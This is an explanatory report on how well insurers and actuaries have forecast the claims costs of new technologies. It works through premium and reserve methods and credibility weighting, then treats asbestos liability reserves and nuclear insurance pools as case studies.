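# How well insurers and actuaries have forecast the effects of new technologies

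## How insurers form expectations and where they record them

An insurer accepts a payment, called a premium, and promises in return to pay for a defined kind of loss. It sells the policy before it knows what the claims will cost, so it has to forecast them, and for some policies the last claim arrives decades later. Actuaries, who specialise in the statistics of claims, do most of the estimating, and underwriters decide which customers to accept and on what terms.

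Insurers forecast claims mainly from records of past claims, so new technologies, which have no such record, make forecasting harder. Asbestos insulation, nuclear reactors, automatic brakes and artificial intelligence have each changed, or promised to change, how often people suffer losses and what those losses cost. This report examines how well insurers and actuaries foresaw the direction, size and timing of these changes. Their forecasts deserve attention because insurers, unlike most commentators on technology, lose their own money when they are wrong. However, much of what the industry publishes about technology has no policy behind it. When an insurer does stake money on an expectation, it seldom states that expectation plainly, so outsiders have to infer it from a price, a reserve, an exclusion or limit in a policy, or a published projection.

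### Who makes each forecast, and what an error costs

The price of a policy is the most familiar record of an insurer's expectations. An actuary estimates what the policy will cost the insurer, and managers then decide what to charge. American insurers generally have to file their rates with state regulators, some of which must approve them before they take effect. An insurer that charges too little pays the shortfall out of its own capital, and one that charges too much loses customers to its rivals. Most policies run for a year, after which the insurer can change the price, so the price mainly reflects what the insurer expects over that year. A car insurer could price every year from now to 2046 correctly without ever forecasting more than a year or so ahead.

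A reserve is money an insurer sets aside for unpaid claims that have already arisen, including those nobody has reported yet. Actuaries estimate it, and since 1990 the association of American state insurance regulators has required most property and liability insurers to obtain a qualified actuary's signed opinion on the figure. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for actuarial students, explains that a reserve that is too low can lead managers to conclude that their old prices more than covered claims, and so to cut prices. The lower prices attract more customers, but the new premiums also fall short of claims, and in the worst case the insurer fails. A reserve that is too high can lead an insurer to raise prices unnecessarily or abandon a profitable line of business.

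Reserves cover payments further into the future for some kinds of insurance than for others. By the end of 2007, American insurers had paid 91% of the estimated cost of that year's physical damage to cars. They had paid 1% of the estimated cost of malpractice policies that cover any injury a doctor causes during the policy year, however late the patient claims. But all reserves cover only events up to the date of the accounts, so they cannot include losses caused by a technology that goes on sale the next year.

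Underwriters and the lawyers who draft policy wording set exclusions, which remove named risks from cover, and limits, which cap what the insurer will pay. An insurer that excludes a harmless risk loses only the premium it could have earned, and its accounts don't record that loss. If it fails to exclude a dangerous risk, it may grant silent cover, meaning that it owes claims on a risk the wording never mentioned. Wording can also stay in use for many years, though each policy lasts only one.

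Insurers often decide to exclude a risk before anyone has priced it. Actuaries at a large insurer told Hogarth and Kunreuther (*Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, 1992) that they first look at the largest loss a new risk could cause and at how the risk would fit with everything else the company insures. They work out a price only if the risk passes that test. An exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how often the insurer expects losses, because the reason for it may only be a worst case the insurer could not afford.

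Published projections come from consultants, brokers, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and, at times, actuarial bodies. They commonly look ten, twenty or thirty years ahead, a much longer period than any insurance price covers. An author whose projection is wrong may lose some reputation but pays no claims as a result, and a consultant may profit from a dramatic forecast if it attracts clients who want advice. Reinsurers have a great deal of money in the insurance market, but usually none of it depends on the figures in their research reports.

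### Building a premium

Actuaries start with frequency, the number of claims per insured unit, and severity, the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the loss cost, the expected claims cost per unit. In their textbook on insurance pricing, Werner and Modlin use the example of an insurer with 2 million insured units, such as cars covered for a year, and 100,000 claims that cost $300 million in total. Frequency is 5%, severity is $3,000 and the loss cost is $150. The insurer collects $400 million in premiums, or $200 per unit.

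The other $50 has to pay for handling claims, for commissions, salaries and taxes, and for the insurer's profit, including a charge for the chance that the estimate is wrong. With an invented split of that $50, the sum looks like this:

Premium = (frequency × severity) + claims handling + other expenses + charge for profit and uncertainty

$200 = (0.05 × $3,000) + $15 + $25 + $10

The loss ratio, claims divided by premium, is 75%. Adding expenses gives a combined ratio of 95%. An insurer loses money on its underwriting when the combined ratio is above 100%.

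Suppose now that a new braking system cuts the frequency of claims by a fifth, to 4%, but that sensors in the bumper raise the average repair bill by a tenth, to $3,300. The loss cost falls to $132. An insurer that accounted for the brakes but not the sensors would expect $120 and charge $170. Its costs would be $172, so it would lose $2 on every car because it correctly predicted a fall in the loss cost but overestimated its size. Drivers may also respond to safer cars by driving more or paying less attention, and either would reduce the saving.

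With a new technology, the charge for uncertainty can grow a good deal larger than $10. Hogarth and Kunreuther found three ways in which actuaries set it:

- Multiply the expected loss by 1 + α, where α is larger the less sure the actuary is of the probability.
- Add an amount that grows with the variance or standard deviation of the losses.
- Choose the lowest premium that keeps the chance of exhausting a given sum of the insurer's money below some limit.

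The actuarial literature gave little guidance on the right value of α, and the actuaries themselves described the adjustment as a matter of judgement.

Insurers have a sound commercial reason for the charge. When several of them estimate an unfamiliar risk, the one with the lowest estimate quotes the lowest price and wins the business, and the lowest estimate is the most likely to be too low. Economists call this the winner's curse, and an insurer that knows about it adds a margin. Other behaviour is harder to explain. Hogarth and Kunreuther asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty, in one version for machines that fail independently and in another for machines that all fail together or not at all. The second version has only two outcomes, so only the average of the possible probabilities should matter. Standard theory therefore predicts the same price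 whether the probability is firm or vague, but the actuaries recommended a higher price when it was vague. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found the same dislike of vague probabilities in surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, and a fear of insolvency that influenced their prices.

In a later experiment, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurance professionals to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from flood, hurricane or fire. In one version, two advisers agreed that the yearly probability was 1%. In the others, they either agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2% or disagreed, one giving 0.5% and the other 2%. For a one-year contract, the insurers asked 25% to 30% more when the probability was vague than when it was 1%. Averaging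 may explain some of this increase. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who had no dislike of uncertainty and averaged the two figures would also charge 25% more. The prices were also hypothetical, since no policies were sold.

A high premium for a new technology does not by itself show whether the insurer expects many losses or just has little idea how many to expect. Managers can also change the actuary's figure to win customers or satisfy a regulator, which makes the price a poorer guide to anyone's forecast.

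### How much weight new evidence gets

Claims data on a new product start out thin, and thin data jump about. Actuaries deal with this by blending the new figures with an older or broader estimate:

Estimate = Z × new observation + (1 − Z) × other information

The weight Z, which lies between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the new data. The classical way to choose it begins by asking how many claims would be enough to justify full weight. If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count scatters around its average with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average. When an insurer expects 100 claims, the standard deviation is 10, or a tenth of the total, and the chance that the actual count lands within 5% of the average is only 38%. More claims make for a steadier figure. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, derive the usual standard by requiring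 a 90% chance of landing within 5%. On the bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the number of claims for full weight is

n₀ = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

This number depends on the standard the actuary chooses. An actuary who wanted 95% certainty would need 1,537 claims, and one who settled for being within 10% would need only 271. Mahler and Dean say that the choice is a judgement, and that in some applications it was made decades ago.

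Below the standard, the weight is Z = √(n ÷ 1,082), where n is the number of claims in the data. The open textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains that the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of claims, so reducing the weight by the same root keeps the error from the new data no larger than it would be at the full standard.

In an invented example, an insurer covers 9,000 cars of a new model with automatic brakes and receives 270 claims in a year, a frequency of 3%. The frequency for its cars in general is 5%. The weight on the new model's own data is √(270 ÷ 1,082), or almost one half, so the estimate for the model is 4%. The model's recorded frequency is 40% below the general one, but the insurer allows for a reduction of only 20%. If the model does as well the following year, the weight rises and the estimate drops closer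 to 3%.

If the actuary counts actual claims, this rule gives less weight to data on cars with better brakes, because they have fewer claims. Data on a car that never crashed would get a weight of zero. Actuaries can avoid this by restating the standard in insured cars, dividing 1,082 by the claim frequency they expected beforehand. At an expected frequency of 5%, full weight requires about 21,600 cars. The standard is also much higher when the actuary wants to estimate the loss cost as well as the frequency, because claim sizes vary too. If the standard deviation of claim size is three times the average, full weight requires ten times as many claims, and 270 claims would get a weight of only about 0.16.

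In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Automated Vehicles and the Insurance Industry* (2018), a task force of American actuaries used a real insurer's pricing model to show how slowly prices can respond to a new technology. The model blends a car's own claims with the rating of the previous year's version and the average for its body style. The task force tested an entirely new car that halves insured losses, assuming the insurer covered 2,500 of them in the first year and 10,000 in the fourth. After four years the model gave the car a discount of 8%, and it gave a car with no losses at all 15%. When the technology halved losses on existing car models that the insurer already covered in large numbers, the average discount after four years was 21% and the largest was 38%.

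A price can thus trail the evidence for years even if no one at the insurer is mistaken. This lag matters a great deal when judging whether insurers saw a technology coming. An insurer may change a price before its own data support the change, but the new price then rests on judgement. Werner and Modlin note that a new or small insurer with few claims of its own often uses its competitors' rates as the "other information". When five insurers charge similar prices for a new risk, four of them may therefore have copied the fifth.

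### Projecting old payments forward

Actuaries set reserves by a different method, because they must estimate how much remains to be paid on accidents that have already happened. The most common is the chain-ladder method, which Friedland calls the development technique. The actuary lists what the insurer has paid so far on each year's accidents, measures how those totals grew in the past and assumes that the totals for recent years will grow in the same proportion. The table below uses invented figures for a kind of insurance that settles every claim within three years. It shows total payments in millions of dollars at the end of 2025, with projections in italics.

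| Year of accident | Paid after 1 year | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 3 years | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 2024 | 50 | 100 | *125* | 25 |
| 2025 | 60 | *120* | *150* | 90 |

In both years for which the insurer has figures, total payments doubled between the first and second year. Between the second and third they grew by a quarter. The actuary therefore multiplies the $100 million paid so far for 2024 by 1.25, and the $60 million paid for 2025 by 2 and then by 1.25. Subtracting those payments leaves $25 million and $90 million, so the reserve is $115 million. Real tables are larger and their growth factors differ from year to year, so the actuary averages the factors and uses judgement. Friedland's figures for American private car insurance as a whole imply that insurers pay about 42% of the final cost in the first twelve months, so an actuary would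 multiply the first year's payments by 2.39.

The estimate depends on the past payment pattern continuing. Suppose that in 2025 a new driver-assistance system begins to turn up in accidents, and investigators need longer to work out who was at fault. The insurer now pays 25% of the final cost in the first year instead of 40%. If it has paid 60, the final cost will be 240 and it still owes 180. Using the 40% from the table, the actuary would set aside only 90. The change is hard to see in the column of first-year payments, because a rise from 50 to 60 looks like ordinary growth.

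An injury that takes twenty years to appear is worse still. First-year payments are zero, and zero times any factor is zero.

Friedland writes that the method also breaks down when the law changes, when a line of business is new and has no history, or when there are too few claims. She warns about large multipliers too. In liability insurance, where claims are paid slowly, the multiplier for the latest year can exceed 10, so one unusual early payment of $1 million adds more than $10 million to the projected total. Disagreement between two versions of the method is a useful warning sign. One version starts from payments, and the other starts from payments plus the insurer's estimates for claims already on file. Their estimates of unpaid claims differed by 4% for the American car insurance industry in a stable period, but by almost 50% for an insurer going through legal reform and changes in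 its own claims department.

In such cases Friedland advises actuaries to adjust the factors or use other techniques, some of which rest on a prior expectation of what claims should cost. This is sensible, but it makes the reserve for a new technology depend more on opinion and less on past claims. Actuaries are already hearing this advice in commercial auto insurance, where reserves have run short even with human drivers. *Navigating the Impact of Vehicle Automation on Commercial Auto Reserving*, in the Actuarial Review, reports that two Milliman consultants told a reserving conference that past payment tables will be less predictive as driverless vehicles spread, and recommended using engineering assessments and scenarios alongside them.

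### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast of a technology's effect on insurance can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another, so it needs several scores. Direction is the easiest to score, and measures whether claims, costs or premiums moved the way the forecaster expected. Size compares the predicted change with the actual one. A forecaster who predicted a 40% fall in claims and saw a 10% fall was right about direction but wrong about size by a factor of four. Timing measures whether the change came when the forecaster expected it, so a forecast with no date gets no credit for timing. The last item is whether the forecaster had money at stake. This does not make a forecast more accurate, but recording it allows a comparison between forecasters who lost money when they were wrong and those who did not.

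The evidence for judging a forecast depends on the type of forecast. The test for a price is the loss ratio once the claims are known, allowing for the lag that credibility weighting introduces. The test for a reserve is its development, the later revision of the first estimate, which accountants call adverse when that estimate was too low. The test for a projection is the actual market figure in the target year. Exclusions are the hardest to judge because an insurer that refuses a risk never sees the claims it avoided. They have to be tested against other parties' losses, which often nobody has added up.

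Scenarios do not fit this scheme, because a scenario describes a possible future and its author need not say how probable it is. The Milliman consultants described a faulty software update that makes hundreds of driverless vehicles malfunction at once across several states. They never called this likely, so they would not be wrong if it never happened, or exactly right if it happened next year. The Casualty Actuarial Society task force likewise considered cars that cut losses by 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but called the percentages illustrative and stated that it was not trying to predict when the technology would arrive. An outsider can still check the link between condition and result, for example whether a new model that halves losses and sells in the assumed numbers has a discount near 8% after four years.

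Even when a forecast includes a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was right. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and ten years pass without one. The chance of that was about 90% if the insurer was right, and about 82% if the true risk was 2% a year.

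## Asbestos: reserves that were repeatedly raised

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn, and for much of the twentieth century shipyards, builders and factories used it to insulate pipes, boilers and walls. People who breathe in its fibres can develop asbestosis, which scars the lungs, lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. These diseases usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. American insurers covered the makers of asbestos products for decades and largely stopped in the mid-1980s. They were still adding to their reserves for the old policies in 2025, which gives asbestos one of the longest records of reserve changes of any product.

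### How old policies came to cover the disease

Most of the cost fell on general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people other than its own employees. The standard wording that American insurers adopted in 1966 covered injuries that happened during the policy year, including those caused by gradual exposure to harmful conditions. It did not mention asbestos, and it set no deadline for claims. An insurer whose policy expired in 1967 could therefore owe money on a lawsuit that began in 2007.

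The policy wording did not settle when a slow disease happens. Suppose a manufacturer bought a policy with a $1 million yearly limit every year from 1955 to 1984, after which its insurers excluded asbestos. Its customers' workers breathed the dust from 1955 to 1964 and fell ill in 1990. American appeals courts gave three different answers between 1980 and 1982. In Forty-Eight Insulations, the court placed the injury in the years of exposure, so ten policies would pay up to $10 million. In Keene, the court included every policy from the first exposure until the disease showed itself, so the insurers would owe up to $30 million. In Eagle-Picher, the court counted only the point at which a doctor could diagnose the disease. Only the 1990 policy would then apply, and because it excluded asbestos, the insurers would owe nothing. Even with a perfect medical forecast, an underwriter in 1955 could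 not have known which of these sums the insurers would owe.

### What doctors and life insurers knew

Some insurers were wary of asbestos by 1918. That year Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, wrote in a US government bulletin that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because of the "assumed" harm of the work. He did not say how many companies did so, and his wording suggests that they had guessed at the danger without measuring it. Refusing such a small group also cost a life insurer very little. The bulletin is good evidence that people in the insurance business suspected a hazard, but liability cover mostly came from other companies, whose underwriters may not have heard of the danger.

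The medical evidence then grew stronger. In 1930 the British investigators Merewether and Price reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist, found in 1955 that men who had worked in an asbestos factory for at least 20 years had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported that cancers of the lung and its lining had caused about seven times the expected number of deaths among 632 insulation workers.

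Selikoff's result mattered most for general liability. A sick factory worker normally claimed from the employer's workers' compensation insurance, but an insulation worker handled other companies' products and might be able to sue those companies. In 1973 a federal appeals court confirmed that such a worker could sue, in the case of Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker. It held that manufacturers had a duty to warn of dangers they could have foreseen, and it treated the danger of asbestos dust as widely recognised since the 1930s.

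None of this affected prices much. Insurers usually based a general liability premium on a firm's sales or payroll and its recent claims, and a disease that takes 20 years to appear does not show up in recent claims. An underwriter in 1955 could reasonably have missed the problem. By 1973 both the disease and the legal route to compensation were public, yet insurers kept selling the cover without an asbestos exclusion for about twelve more years.

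### Successive estimates of the total

Since the 1990s, the rating agency AM Best, which judges whether insurers can pay their claims, has estimated the American insurance industry's total asbestos losses. Each estimate covers all past and projected future payments, minus what reinsurers will repay.

| Date of estimate | Total asbestos losses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $40 billion | |
| May 2001 | $65 billion | +$25 billion (63%) |
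| December 2009 | $75 billion | +$10 billion (15%) |
| December 2012 | $85 billion | +$10 billion (13%) |
| November 2016 | $100 billion | +$15 billion (18%) |
| December 2025 | $100 billion | none |

The first two figures appear in Insurance Journal (2001), and the next two in Claims Journal (2009) and Canadian Underwriter's *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses to $85 billion* (2012). The last two come from an A.M. Best release and from AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*. The 1997 asbestos estimate was 60% below the current one. In the mid-1990s many forecasters also expected pollution claims to far exceed asbestos claims, and AM Best's estimate for pollution was $56 billion. Its pollution estimate is now $46 billion, less than half the figure for asbestos.

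Insurers' reserves fell short by much more than AM Best's projections did. Milliman's *Asbestos* (2002) cited AM Best data showing that American insurers had paid $22 billion by the end of 2000 and held $10 billion in reserve. AM Best's figures for the end of 2024 imply that payments had reached about $82 billion, with another $14.5 billion in reserve. Payments since 2000 and the remaining reserve therefore total about $75 billion, compared with the $10 billion that insurers had set aside.

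However, insurers may not have believed the $10 billion figure. In May 2001 AM Best thought their reserves were $33 billion short, and Milliman's actuaries put the gap at $38 billion. AM Best expected the industry to "pay as you go" for another year or two, adding to reserves roughly as bills came in. Every addition reduces reported profit, and asbestos had raised some insurers' combined ratios by up to 15 points in 2000. Part of the shortfall came from a decision to delay recognizing losses, so it overstates how badly the insurers' actuaries forecast the claims.

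AM Best tended to raise its estimate of insurers' total asbestos losses when the losses already recorded were close to it or above it. By the end of 2008 insurers had paid or reserved more than $66 billion, which exceeded the $65 billion that AM Best expected them to lose in total. Altonji (2010), in *Asbestos and Pollution*, a presentation for AM Best, put the amount paid or reserved a year later at $68.2 billion. Insurers then recorded about $2 billion of new losses a year, a rate that would have taken the total to roughly $74 billion by the end of 2012 and $83 billion by the end of 2016. AM Best raised its estimate from $75 billion in 2012 and from $85 billion in 2016.

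AM Best predicted the timing of payments better than it predicted the totals. In 2001 it forecast a surge lasting three to five years, after which payments would level off and eventually decline. Altonji's figures show insurers paying $2.4 billion in 2005, $3.2 billion in 2008 and $2.4 billion in 2009, and payments had fallen to $1.8 billion by 2024. But AM Best also expected the remaining claims to emerge within 10 to 20 years, and insurers were still recording new losses 24 years later.

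### Why each estimate was too low

Bankruptcies spread the cost to companies that had expected to pay little. When a manufacturer goes bankrupt, lawsuits against it stop, and claimants' lawyers ask the remaining defendants for more. According to Milliman's actuaries, demands on the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox for comparable claims rose by 50%, and sometimes by 400%, just before it too went bankrupt. Eight companies with heavy asbestos litigation filed for bankruptcy in 2000 and the first half of 2001. Courts also set a deadline for claims against each bankrupt company, and lawyers preparing those claims often discovered that their clients had handled other companies' products too.

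The lawyers then sued distributors, installers and other businesses on the edge of the industry. This raised insurers' costs even where the worker's total compensation stayed the same, because every new defendant had its own old policies that had not yet been used for asbestos claims. An actuary who had correctly estimated the policy limits available to the original manufacturers would still have missed the payments under these other policies.

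Defendants also found more cover in policies they had already used up. The yearly limit in the invented example above applied only to claims about a company's products. A standard policy also covered injuries that the company's operations caused, such as from dust its employees raised while installing insulation, generally with no yearly limit. A manufacturer that had used up its $30 million of product cover could argue that some of the claims against it arose from installation. Insurance Journal listed this reclassification among the causes of the 2001 revision, and Altonji still listed a "subtle shift away from products" as a reason for the increase in 2009.

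Later revisions also reflected the cost of each claim. Altonji noted that mesothelioma made up a growing share of claims, and Milliman's actuaries had estimated that a mesothelioma claimant received about 30 times as much as someone with a non-cancerous condition. Awards and settlements had also grown by the time of the 2012 revision (Insurance Journal, 2012). AM Best's explanation in 2016 included better treatments, earlier diagnosis and changing legal strategies (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2016). Better treatment presumably raises the cost because patients live longer and need more care.

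### Exclusions and the losses at Lloyd's

Insurers began excluding asbestos from new general liability policies in the mid-1980s. American asbestos consumption had peaked in 1973 and fallen by roughly four fifths by 1985, so the exclusions removed a risk that was already shrinking. They could not change the policies from previous decades that still produce claims. The exclusions deserve little credit as forecasts, because lawsuits had been arriving for more than ten years and Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, had filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Insurers have started to exclude some AI risks much earlier, before any comparable losses.

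The damage was especially severe at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates accept risks. Lloyd's had insured and reinsured much American liability business. Each syndicate traded for one year and, usually two years after that, paid a later syndicate to take over its remaining claims. If this payment was too small, the newer investors bore the shortfall. People who joined in the 1980s could owe money on policies from the 1940s, and individual investors, called Names, had unlimited liability. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on business from 1988 to 1992. Asbestos and pollution were major causes, though storms and the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform also contributed.

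In 1996 Lloyd's transferred its pre-1993 liabilities to a new company, Equitas, set up only to pay them off. Equitas also reserved too little for asbestos. Milliman's actuaries reported that Equitas added $2.5 billion to its asbestos provision in the year to March 2001, after a similar increase the year before.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Insurers usually say that judges and lawyers caused the error, and that no analysis of claims data could have predicted what they would do. The second point is largely true. For the first 20 years there were no payments to use in the chain-ladder method. Once payments started, the pattern for the first manufacturers was a poor guide to what installers and distributors would owe. Courts also combined the claims of healthy and sick workers, which raised awards for the healthy ones, and lawyers moved cases to places where juries were sympathetic. Milliman's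 actuaries described one defendant with about 16% of its open cases in Mississippi, although the share of claimants who had lived or worked there was only a small fraction of that.

But forecasters had evidence other than claims data, including estimates of how many workers had been exposed to asbestos. When Johns-Manville went bankrupt, the first study for the trust that pays its claimants assumed that 18 to 20 million workers had been exposed. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many experts believed the number was about 28 million. By the time of Milliman's article, the trust's estimate was above 80 million, or above 100 million if it included industries that had not yet sent it claims. The article gives this as one reason why earlier forecasts of new claims were too low. Forecasters could count exposed workers without predicting court rulings, although lawsuits probably did draw attention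 to workplaces that the early counts had missed.

The dates also weaken the defence. The main rulings on which policies must pay came between 1980 and 1982, some fifteen years before AM Best's $40 billion estimate. They help to explain why the original premiums were too low, but not why estimates rose by another $60 billion after 1997. Forecasters in the 1990s had seen one huge bankruptcy and could have considered the effect of several more. AM Best then changed its estimate four times, always upward. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, the chance of four increases would have been one in sixteen. This is only modest evidence of bias, but it is consistent with a forecaster assuming after each legal surprise that there would be no more.

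Actuaries did develop methods that relied less on past payment patterns. One was ground-up modelling, in which the insurer estimates future claims for each company it covered and works out which old policies would pay. Altonji's presentation described three cruder tests that AM Best used to check an individual insurer:

- its share of the premiums in the years when insurers sold the exposed policies;
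- its share of the industry's asbestos and pollution payments to date;
- its survival ratio, which is its reserve divided by its yearly payments.

For an example company, these gave shortfalls of $47.0 million, $47.4 million and $52.0 million, and AM Best took the average, $48.8 million. Its benchmark survival ratio for asbestos, the number of years that reserves would last at the current year's rate of payment, was 11. The industry's ratio was about nine and a half at the end of 2009 and about eight at the end of 2024. A low ratio can mean that claims are running out or that the insurer has reserved too little, and an analyst cannot tell which from the ratio alone.

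### Additions since 2024

Insurers have continued to raise their estimates. AM Best reported that new asbestos losses rose 37.3% in 2024 to $1.5 billion, the highest in five years. An S&P analysis covered in Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) put the rise at nearly 29% and year-end reserves at $12.4 billion, about $2 billion less than AM Best's reserve figure. The increase came from about a dozen large insurers, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025).

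Two of those insurers added more in 2025. Travelers (2025) increased its asbestos reserves by $277 million after its annual review, and The Hartford added $165 million for asbestos and pollution together in the fourth quarter. In the same quarters, both companies found that they had reserved too much overall for other kinds of older claims, by $152 million in Travelers' business insurance division and $177 million at The Hartford, so general over-optimism about old claims does not explain their asbestos shortfalls.

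Most insurers can afford these additions, but Sochurek (2025), of the claims consultancy KCIC, warned that old asbestos and pollution policies can still bankrupt an insurer, citing the failures of Bedivere in 2021 and Arrowood in 2023. By the end of 2024, insurers had paid or reserved all but $3 billion of the $100 billion in losses that AM Best expected. If they continued to record losses at the 2024 rate, they would reach the full amount at the end of 2026.

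## Nuclear power and the year 2000 bug: cover limited before losses occurred

Insurers excluded asbestos only after more than a decade of lawsuits, but they limited cover for nuclear power and the year 2000 bug before losses occurred. In 1956, before the United States had a commercial nuclear power station, American insurers decided how much they could pay for a reactor accident and began excluding nuclear damage from almost every other policy. Forty years later, they excluded losses from the year 2000 bug. In both cases insured losses were far smaller than many people had feared, but that alone does not show whether the insurers had forecast badly.

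### The nuclear pools and the gap above them

The owners of the first reactors wanted liability cover of $50 million or more. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the American nuclear regulator (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). The insurers responded by forming pools, in which each company promises to pay a fixed share of every loss. In 1968, the actuary Richard McClure reported in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* that one liability pool had 138 members and could cover $46.5 million per reactor, and a second, with 105 members, added $13.5 million. Together they offered $60 million for injury and damage to the public, and insurers offered another $60 million for damage to the plant itself.

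Congress wanted to know how the pools' $60 million of cover compared with the damage from a bad accident. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency then in charge of nuclear power, answered in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), known as WASH-740. The report assumed the worst possible accident at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat in a typical location. Such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The pools would have paid for less than 1% of the damage. The AEC considered such an accident extremely unlikely, but it based this judgement on a poll of experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

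The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with the gap in two ways. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the law capped everyone's combined liability at the resulting $560 million. The cap was 8% of the WASH-740 figure, so in the worst case the Act would have cancelled far more in claims than it paid. The government charged reactor owners a small fee for its promise, but this fee wasn't based on an estimate of risk either. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that the government set it by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number.

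Insurers then wrote nuclear exclusions into fire, home, car, boiler and general liability policies. According to McClure, they did this because each company had already pledged to the pools the most it could afford to lose in one accident, and claims under its other policies would have taken it past that limit. Hospitals and factories that used small amounts of radioactive material did not pose this danger, so insurers generally let them keep their ordinary liability cover. Claims from them were low.

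The pools also prevented an injury that developed slowly from drawing on the limits of many annual policies, the way asbestos claims later did. A nuclear liability policy had no expiry date and a single limit that applied for as long as it was in force. After it ended, the public had two years to make claims, which insurers later extended to ten.

### Prices without losses

The people who set the first liability rates had only the government's safety record to go on, and it was very good. They scored each reactor on its type, use, size, location and containment, and used the score to price the first $1 million of cover. Each further million cost less. In McClure's example, if the first million of cover for a reactor cost $50,000 a year, $74 million, the maximum from 1966, would cost $339,000.

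In that example, the last $14 million of cover cost $1,000 per million each year. As a forecast, that price would imply a yearly chance of at most one in a thousand of a loss that large. But the pools charged at least that much for any power reactor, however safe, so nobody could work out an accident probability from the prices of the top layers of cover. McClure defended such minimum charges, even for hazards "so remote as to be non-existent", as the cost of keeping money available. He compared them with the quarter to half a percent that banks charged for standby loans, although his lowest example, $18,750 for $74 million, works out at 0.025%, about a tenth of the banks' lowest rate.

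Insurance on the plants themselves produced more data. McClure, in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, reported in 1972 that the pools had earned about $47 million in premiums since 1959 and lost nearly $15 million. The largest single loss was about $3.5 million. Despite this record, insurers opposed a price cut because a single accident could cost $100 million, more than twice the premiums they had earned.

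A committee of five actuaries proposed a compromise. It divided the expected loss cost equally between the first $5 million of each loss and everything above that. Data on large fires suggested that less than half belonged in the upper part, but engineers and underwriters thought contamination made a catastrophe more likely. The committee then had to decide how much weight to give the absence of any loss above $5 million. It used a different credibility formula from the square-root rule:

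Z = P ÷ (P + $500 million)

Here P is the premium earned over the past 20 years, or since the start if that was more recent. With about $47 million earned, Z was roughly 0.09, which the committee's table rounded to 0.10. Thirteen years without a large loss therefore counted for a tenth of the estimate, and the rest was based on judgement. The first year's price cut was 7.7%. McClure calculated that if no large losses occurred, the cut would exceed 30% in 1979.

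In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The clean-up cost about $973 million, and the plant's insurers paid their limit of about $300 million, more than six times what the pools had earned in premiums by 1971. McClure had expected the pools to earn about $500 million by 1982. The third of premiums allotted to large losses would then have been about $166 million, little more than half of what the insurers paid. The committee was right to doubt that losses would stay low, but even its cautious allowance was probably too small.

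### Six decades of liability claims

The accident cost the liability pools much less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety role, says the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and that the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The reactor had released very little radiation, with no detectable effect on anyone's health. Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that no American nuclear incident has ever caused public damage above the first layer of private insurance.

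From 1957 to 2018 the liability pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, recorded 243 incidents and spent about $371 million on them. It spent almost two and a half times as much on lawyers and investigations as on compensation. Ten class actions accounted for $291 million of the total, and most class actions failed. Most claims since the 1980s have alleged harm from years of low-level exposure or a fall in the value of nearby homes, not the damage from a meltdown that an underwriter in 1957 might have expected.

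Because they might be charging too much, the insurers put roughly three quarters of each liability premium into a reserve and, ten years later, refunded whatever had not been spent on claims. McClure shows that policyholders got back about 99% of the reserve for 1958. The refund fell to 21.5% for premiums paid in 1989 and recovered to 92% for those paid in 2008. By 2018 refunds totaled $782 million, or about 62% of the reserve premiums paid up to 2008. The insurers kept the investment income, which was around half of their earnings from the business, so a nuclear premium worked partly as a ten-year loan from the utility to its insurer.

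### Was the price too high?

In 1968 McClure wrote that it was "simply not known yet" whether premiums were too high or too low. Arceneaux and colleagues, drawing on material from the pool itself, report that underwriters still relied mainly on judgement more than sixty years after the first policies. By then American reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a catastrophic release of radiation. The American record alone is too short to rule out a rate of one catastrophe in 3,000 reactor-years, because at that rate the chance of having had none would still be about one in four.

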